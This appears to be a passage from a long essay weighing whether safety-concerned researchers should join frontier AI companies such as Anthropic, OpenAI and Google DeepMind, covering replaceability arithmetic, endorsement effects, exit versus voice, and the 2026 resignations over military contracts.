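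People disagree most about *w*. One expert in the 2023 survey, who leaned towards taking these jobs, said the advice would probably change if speeding up capabilities by a month did much more harm than speeding up alignment research by a month did good. Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend.

Another expert gives a reason to think *w* is high. Suppose a safety problem takes 20 years to solve without AGI and 10 years with it, and humanity has only five years after AGI arrives before somebody causes a catastrophe. Researchers can solve half the problem in those five years, so they need ten years before AGI to solve the other half. If they have less than ten, each year by which AGI arrives sooner leaves another twentieth of the problem unsolved.

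On the other side, 80,000 Hours notes that if companies slow their research while the supply of chips keeps growing, progress could be more sudden later, when the models are more dangerous. Ellen objects that the companies' own purchases encourage chip makers to produce more, so the supply wouldn't grow in the same way without them. Some experts also think that if AGI comes sooner, fewer companies will be close to building it, which would make coordination easier. A researcher who accepts these arguments might put *w* below 1 and join even if he counts all the harm as his own, in which case he doesn't need the replaceability argument.

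### When safety research speeds up capabilities

One piece of research often contributes to both safety and capabilities, which the example treats as separate products. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the company trains the model to give highly rated ones. Researchers regard it as an alignment technique, and it has helped to control models. According to 80,000 Hours, it has arguably also sped up the whole field, because a model that does what people want is more useful and attracts more investment. The charity guesses that much alignment research still reduces risk, but calls the question very controversial.

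Suppose each unit of safety progress also produces 0.2 units of capabilities that the earlier figures left out. The researcher then adds 1.2 units of capabilities and his replacement adds 1.02. The difference grows from 0.1 to 0.18, so *w* has to be below about 2.2 instead of 4. Part of the harm he adds comes from his being better at safety work. If *w* is above 5, each unit of safety work does more harm than good, and it would be better if the company hired someone who did less of it.

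The amount of spillover varies with the kind of work. One expert in 80,000 Hours' survey worries most about research that makes it more efficient to train large models that understand the world. Aligning an existing model makes it more useful but adds little to its understanding, so this expert expects such work to reduce the risk. Others are less confident that pure safety work is harmless, because it can conceal the signs of a deeper problem or lead a company to release a model it would otherwise have considered too risky.

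Alignment also leaves some dangers in place. Deogin (2025), in *Safety Conscious Researchers should leave Anthropic*, argues that people who worry about AI have often concentrated on misuse and on models that escape control, while conflict and extreme concentrations of power matter too. A model that reliably obeys is safer in one respect, but it also gives more power to whoever commands it. A researcher should count work as safety progress only if it reduces the total danger.

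Companies could limit some of this spillover by not publishing methods that help rivals train stronger models, as several of the experts recommend. But safety researchers elsewhere couldn't use the unpublished methods, and the company that employs the researcher would still benefit from them in its own models.

### The endorsement a respected hire lends

A well-known safety researcher gives a company more than his research, because other people may take his decision to join as evidence that the company is trustworthy. Carlsmith lists this among the objections to his move to Anthropic, and says he wrote the post partly to make clear how much endorsement the move implies. He feels more comfortable at Anthropic than he would at some competitors, but he also says that neither Anthropic nor anyone else has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely.

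Few new employees publish anything as critical of their employer as Carlsmith's post. It should correct the impression among its readers, but many more people will hear only that a prominent critic of the AI race has joined Anthropic. Carlsmith showed the post to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it. They agreed that he needs the company's approval only for writing about his work there, so he is free to repeat his criticisms.

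For this kind of harm, the replaceability argument is weak when the researcher is famous. A less famous candidate might do 90% of his capabilities work but would bring hardly any of his reputation, just as an ordinary physicist couldn't have lent a Nobel laureate's name to "Star Wars". His reputation and experience make both his safety work and his endorsement hard to replace. If the endorsement is worth 0.2 units of capabilities to the company, because it attracts other good researchers, his added harm in the original example triples from 0.1 to 0.3, and the threshold for *w* falls from 4 to about 1.3.

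An endorsement does harm only if the company doesn't deserve it. If Anthropic really is more careful than its rivals, an endorsement that leads researchers and customers to choose it over a worse company may do good. But outsiders usually can't tell how much a hire's approval is based on private knowledge, and a new hire has had little chance to acquire any.

Career advisers also lend their reputations to the companies they recommend. One commenter asked Ellen's critics at 80,000 Hours whether recommending jobs at these companies gives them a "Halo Effect", since the charity is known for wanting people to do good. Ellen suggested linking to the charity's advice on reducing the harm in each listing, because many people who use its job board never read the long review. That would have taken little effort, and the applicants who had thought least about the risks would have benefited most.

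### Too many safety researchers in one company

Each hire also affects where the field's expertise is concentrated. *Have we already lost?* estimates that in 2024 Anthropic employed more of the world's AI safety talent, weighted by skill, than any other organisation, but less than half of the total, and that by April 2026 it clearly had a majority. The essay offers no count. It also says that the safety community hardly exists independently of Anthropic, which one commenter called an exaggeration. Commenters also doubted that this is true of people who work on policy or public opinion. It is more plausible for technical research.

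Concentrating talent has advantages. Researchers inside a frontier AI company can study the strongest models and use far more computing power. Many of the most worrying behaviours don't appear in small models. Companies also don't publish everything they learn, so outsiders may spend months finding something insiders already know. If the best hope is for one careful company to lead and use its lead to take fewer risks, most of the talent has to go to that company.

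But if Anthropic is wrong about an important question, most of the people best able to notice will be working from its assumptions and will own its shares. Carlsmith acknowledges the danger of groupthink and says that concentrating so many of them at one company may make people less willing to criticise it. He accepts making the problem slightly worse by joining because he thinks this job suits him better than those elsewhere.

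*Don't just aim for frontier labs* (2026), written by someone with 15 years' experience in cybersecurity, compares AI with that field, where experts work throughout the economy and not only at the companies that build the underlying tools. The essay calls the idea that safety work ends where a product is made the "factory-gate fallacy". The comparison is persuasive for hospitals, banks and governments that use AI, but less so for the danger that worries Carlsmith most, because a hospital's safety team can't change how Anthropic trains its next model.

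Concentration also changes the replacement figures. A company that already attracts most of the best safety researchers probably has an excellent second choice, who might do 0.9 units of safety work, compared with 0.6 for a less popular employer's second choice. A small non-profit or a government institute may have no comparable candidate. A researcher can therefore be easy to replace at Anthropic but very hard to replace elsewhere, even though Anthropic would give him better tools. One of the 2023 experts would most like alignment researchers to spend part of their careers inside these companies and part outside.

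## What employees achieved by staying and by resigning

An engineer who already works on a harmful project faces the replaceability argument again whenever she thinks about leaving. If she resigns, the company will hire someone else, and she will lose any influence from inside. To judge how much she would give up, she can look at what others at AI companies achieved by staying and by resigning.

### Exit, voice and the threat to leave

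The economist Albert Hirschman gave these choices their usual names in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Exit means leaving an organisation, and voice means trying to change it by complaining or arguing. Exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about a problem are often the first to leave. But Hirschman also thought a credible threat to leave strengthens voice, since managers have more reason to listen to someone they might lose.

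The strength of a threat to resign depends on how replaceable the person is. Suppose giving in would cost a company $100 million. If replacing each of 100 ordinary engineers would cost $500,000, losing all of them would cost $50 million, so the company wouldn't give in even if it were sure they would leave. If losing one star would cost $400 million, the company should give in once it thinks she is more than 25% likely to leave.

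OpenAI's employees made the most successful threat to resign together in November 2023, after the board dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees said they might leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Altman was back within five days. OpenAI could not have replaced almost its entire staff, and Microsoft had promised them jobs. But the employees were defending their chief executive, and many also had a planned sale of their shares to protect. Employees have not made a threat on that scale to stop work they thought harmful.

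Such a threat is weak when it comes from someone who stays because of the replaceability argument. If the engineer is right that the company could fill her post within a week, her managers won't worry much about losing her. The safety researcher may be harder to replace, but if he says that leaving would let in someone more careless, his managers can infer that he will stay. Hirschman saw a similar weakness in US officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but did not resign. Their colleagues came to expect their objections and could discount them in advance. He also warned that when an organisation does serious public harm, its members may feel more obliged to stay as it gets worse, because they think they are preventing something even worse.

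### An attempt to stop Google's Pentagon contract

In early 2026, Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, looked for a threat that Google would take seriously. He first wanted the company to stop selling cloud services to US immigration agencies, and then to refuse a military contract that lacked limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance (*Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner, 2026). He thought Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but that ten people who were hard to replace might be enough, or perhaps even one.

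Turner had in mind Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of its Gemini models. In 2018 Dean had signed a pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons, so Turner reasoned that he had in a sense already agreed to quit if Google signed the deal. Turner collected about 250 signatures on a petition asking Dean to stop it. Several senior employees signalled that they would back Dean if he confronted Sundar Pichai, the chief executive. Turner also took holiday to write a 25-page proposal, so that Dean would have something definite to ask for. It would have required human control over each use of force, banned AI profiling of people who weren't already under investigation, and created a seven-person body to review defence contracts.

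Turner and Dean had lunch on 17 March. Dean did not take up Turner's suggestion that he head the review body. On 1 April Turner sent the proposal to Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. Turner never received an evaluation, and by the end of April Google had signed.

Turner infers that Dean never threatened to resign, because he would have expected such a threat to win at least some binding limits. But a threat could have failed, because the government had just tried to drive away Anthropic's customers and Pichai might have feared the same treatment more than losing Dean. Dean left in August to found a start-up, after Pichai had held several meetings to persuade him to stay. The meetings support Turner's view that Google considered Dean hard to replace. But there is no public evidence that Dean left over the contract,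 or that anyone made the threat on which Turner's plan depended.

The campaign may still have slowed the deal. In March Dean and other Google researchers signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. The New York Times reported, in a passage Turner quotes, that the brief added to some officials' worries that Google might back out of military work, as it had in 2018. If so, employees made their company a less attractive supplier just by disagreeing in public. But Google signed the deal about six weeks after that report. Turner also accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms and that Elon Musk's xAI would have supplied its models anyway.

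### What has changed after employees objected

Employees have had their clearest successes in changing what they are allowed to say. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements, which, according to 80,000 Hours, stopped them from criticising the company or acknowledging that the agreements existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, resigned that spring and refused to sign, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. After Vox reported on the agreements, there was a public outcry, and OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from them. Kokotajlo's refusal contributed to this result, but so did the journalists who obtained the documents. He also had to leave before he could refuse, so this success came more from resignation and publicity than from influence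 inside the company.

Google employees used labour law to win a similar change without resigning. In 2024 a senior executive told staff not to comment, inside or outside the company, on the US government's antitrust case against it. The Alphabet Workers Union filed a complaint with the National Labor Relations Board, and in April 2025 it announced an agreement protecting workers' right to discuss the case (*Union Victory Against Google's Antitrust Gag Order*, 2025). But the dispute was not about AI, and a company gives up much less by letting staff talk about a lawsuit than by turning down a contract.

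OpenAI's Superalignment team shows that a company's promise about the work itself may be worth little. OpenAI announced the team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI far more capable than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. The team's leaders, Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, both resigned in May 2024. OpenAI then broke up the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had become a lower priority than products. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests and that it never received anything close to the promised share.

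OpenAI replaced both leaders quickly. Jakub Pachocki became chief scientist, and John Schulman, a co-founder, took over Leike's alignment work. In August, Schulman left for Anthropic, where Leike had already gone. Anyone who had advised Leike to stay because his successor would care less about safety would have been wrong about Schulman. The team was the greater loss, and nobody rebuilt it in the same form. Some of its research probably continued at Anthropic, so the field may have lost less than OpenAI did.

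In February 2026 Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop swarms of drones that respond to voice commands, although its entry was among the successful ones. Bloomberg, which Turner quotes, saw records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review. This is the best recent evidence that objections within a company can change its work, but it isn't proof. Google officially cited a lack of resources, and the reports don't identify anyone whose argument was decisive. Other entrants remained, so Google's withdrawal may not have stopped the technology from being developed.

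OpenAI's changes to its Pentagon agreement are harder to attribute to employees. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports that the deal caused dissent among staff, customer boycotts of ChatGPT and at least one senior resignation. Altman apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said he would renegotiate parts of it. Employees and customers were making much the same demands at the same time, and OpenAI, which sells to the public, may have worried more about its customers.

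The drone contest also shows a selection problem in all this evidence. If reporters had not seen Google's records, outsiders would know only the official explanation. Managers who give way to a private objection have little reason to announce it, and confidentiality rules usually stop the employee from disclosing it, whereas a public resignation is meant to attract attention. Someone who counts only the known cases will therefore underestimate what people achieve by staying.

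Failed objections are often invisible too. Google's policy staff did not answer Turner's proposal, and outsiders know this only because he resigned and wrote about it. Turner judges claims of private influence by the decisions where it should have had the most effect. He says that if employees with a "seat at the table" could not get one binding provision into the Pentagon contract, it is hard to see when they would succeed. That contract was a hard test because the government was threatening companies that refused its terms. But OpenAI signed under similar pressure, and legal experts told Nolan that OpenAI's published terms looked stricter than Google's.

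### What limits an insider

An employee can influence a contract most easily before the company signs it, when she may not know about it. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many colleagues didn't know about the Pentagon deal because Google never clearly said that it was negotiating or had signed one. Turner reached senior people mainly by writing to them uninvited, and he couldn't make them reply.

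Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in DeepMind's London office, was mainly concerned about Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion agreement under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to Israel. Google made the agreement in 2021, long before she began objecting, and has said the work is not directed at highly sensitive or classified military tasks. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that the contract bars the companies from shutting down their services or denying them to particular government bodies. So when Liguori wrote to her team about Nimbus in August 2025, Google could hardly have done what she wanted without breaking the contract.

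A senior manager also refused her request to raise Nimbus at a team meeting. She then posted news articles in internal channels, and she says those containing the word "genocide" disappeared for breaking a rule against aggressive language. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Project Maven, told Fortune that the company closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after the Maven protest. Nolan also thinks layoffs have weakened employees' bargaining power. Google told the BBC that it has dedicated channels for raising concerns and strict policies against retaliation.

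A company can also reassign the employees whose job is to raise objections. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports that Google is transferring its 90-person AI responsibility team from DeepMind to its global affairs division. Critics fear that the team will lose independence, access to information and some of its ability to detect threats. The staff might all keep their jobs and still have less influence, because they would be further from the researchers whose work they assess.

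Whistleblowing, which means reporting wrongdoing to a regulator or the public, has its own limits. British law protects certain disclosures about crimes or dangers to health and safety, even if a contract forbids them. But an engineer who objects to a legal military contract may have no wrongdoing to report. Once military staff run a model on a classified network, the company's engineers may never learn how anyone uses it. Safety researchers may have evidence that alarms specialists but doesn't persuade a politician or a judge.

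An insider can usually blow the whistle only once. Even if the law prevents the company from dismissing her, managers can keep her away from sensitive work afterwards. This gives her a reason to wait for stronger evidence, but while she waits she may become unable or unwilling to speak. Suppose that each year there is a one in five chance that she changes her mind, loses her access or becomes too dependent on her salary to speak. After three years, the chance that she is still able and willing to act is about 51%.

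80,000 Hours has warned that unvested shares make it costly to leave these companies. The charity adds that governments and independent evaluators may hesitate to hire someone who still owns shares in a company they oversee or test. These are among the places where a departing safety researcher might most want to work, and if they won't hire him, his threat to leave is less believable.

### Whether insiders come to agree with their employers

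Someone who joins a company to argue with it may gradually stop arguing. Some of the people 80,000 Hours consulted advised against working at frontier AI companies because colleagues can change a person's views by social influence alone. The charity thinks a complete reversal of views is unlikely, since leading companies are already somewhat concerned about the risks. It adds that colleagues may have good arguments, in which case the employee's beliefs improve.

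These are impressions, and a survey comparing employees with outsiders couldn't confirm them, because people who trust a company are more likely to join it and people who lose trust are more likely to leave. If 50 of 100 employees have serious doubts and 30 of those 50 resign, the share with doubts falls from 50% to about 29%, although nobody has changed their mind. To measure drift, researchers would have to question the same people before they joined and again some years later, including those who had left.

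In a passage from the book *The Infinity Machine* that Turner quotes, Hassabis says that he and his co-founders first wanted a legal structure that would protect safety without requiring anyone to trust Google. After Google refused, he concluded that a governance board would probably fail in a crisis anyway, and that it was better to earn Google's trust and be present when it made decisions. He describes this change of mind as growing up. In February 2025 he co-wrote the announcement that removed Google's promise not to build AI for weapons, and he later gave as his reason that the world had become more dangerous.

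There are serious arguments for both changes. OpenAI's board failed in a crisis in 2023, when it tried to remove Altman. Wars and tension between states have also given many people outside Google reasons to reconsider military work. But as Turner points out, Hassabis gave up on an independent structure only after Google had turned it down. His later view was also compatible with keeping his job. It could still be right, but his change of mind is weak evidence that the arguments for it are good.

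Turner thinks people should commit to principles in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of them later. Hassabis replies, in effect, that anyone who sets such principles years ahead will probably choose the wrong ones. A new employee can take both points seriously by writing down what would make her resign and giving the list to a friend who neither works at the company nor owns its shares. If she later wants to change the list, she has to explain why to that friend.

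### The resignations of 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned on 9 February 2026. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes his letter to colleagues. He warned that "the world is in peril" and wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions. He did not name a decision he wanted Anthropic to reverse, so nobody can say whether his resignation succeeded.

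Sharma's letter is more informative about what he had done by staying. According to Gizmodo, he listed research on sycophancy (the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear) and defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism that Anthropic had put into use. He also helped write one of the first AI safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. This is real safety work inside a frontier AI company, but the account is his own, and a replacement might have done much of it.

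Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, announced her resignation in a New York Times essay two days after Sharma's. She objected specifically to the company's plans for advertising and feared that ChatGPT could manipulate its users. The essay reached far more people than an internal memo would have, but there is no public sign that OpenAI changed its plans because of it.

Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned on 7 March over the Pentagon agreement. She thought that AI had a proper role in national security, but that OpenAI had rushed the announcement before settling the safeguards on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Her resignation can't have caused the improved terms, because OpenAI had announced them five days earlier. She may have pressed for them while she was still there, but they were evidently not enough to keep her.

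A Google director resigned in June, but the company kept the Pentagon contract. *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reports that the director said management had lost its moral compass and that leaving had become "unavoidable". An account reposted as *Only choice to resign* (2026) says that the director had signed an open letter on military work in 2018 and cited the principles Pichai published that year. If so, the director stayed for eight years after seeing employees win.

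Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher, and Liguori both left DeepMind in October. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) reproduces much of a BBC report on them. Kirsch told the BBC that Google's oversight was not good enough for it to safely deploy AI in classified settings or develop superintelligence in future. His objection therefore covered both military contracts and the dangers that worry safety researchers.

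Liguori stopped working the day after Google announced the Pentagon contract in April, using sick leave and holiday until she formally resigned. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) quotes her resignation letter, in which she urged colleagues to "stay human" and wrote that she no longer expected the company's technology to benefit society on balance. She told Breese that she still saw value in fighting from inside, but that the mental toll had become too great. An estimate of how much an employee could achieve by staying has to account for how long she can bear to stay.

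The October resignations led to one change. Google's contracts in Britain banned employees from criticising the company for life. Liguori broke the ban when she spoke to reporters, knowing that Google might sue her. International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reports that the two departures prompted British colleagues to check their contracts, and that some then protested. Google removed the restriction for new employees. Breese, who gives Liguori part of the credit, says an executive also told British staff that the company would not enforce it against former employees who criticise Google.

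The order of events supports Breese, although the colleagues who stayed and protested deserve credit too. Their protest meant that the clause was causing Google trouble with its current employees. The concession is incomplete, because existing contracts still contain the clause and Google could change its mind about enforcing it. Like OpenAI in 2024, Google gave way on what former employees may say but kept the business they had objected to. The change may matter more later, because a threat to resign is more effective when the employee could speak freely afterwards.

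### Whether the companies replaced them

Little is known about who took over from the people who resigned in 2026, or whether their work slowed. Breese mentions that Liguori's former team has advertised new posts but doesn't say whether hers is among them. An anonymous DeepMind employee told the BBC that many people who had joined for the company's original mission could leave, but that there was "a pipeline of people" at the start of their careers who could replace them.

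Even a long vacancy would not have hindered the work Liguori opposed. She was using AI to route electricity through power grids more efficiently, so a vacancy would have delayed a project she thought useful in itself. She was troubled that such projects made Google look good, and called her work "building the nice face of the devil". A replacement could do the work just as well and would improve Google's image in the same way, but probably wouldn't criticize the company to the BBC.

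The same anonymous employee said that the departures could become "a changing of the guard". People who apply to DeepMind now can read about its military contracts first, so those who join are less likely to object than those who joined when the company still promised not to work on weapons. Google could then replace the research of everyone who left and still have fewer critics on its staff. Losing a critic therefore also counts against resigning, especially for a worker who is one of the few on her team who would speak up.
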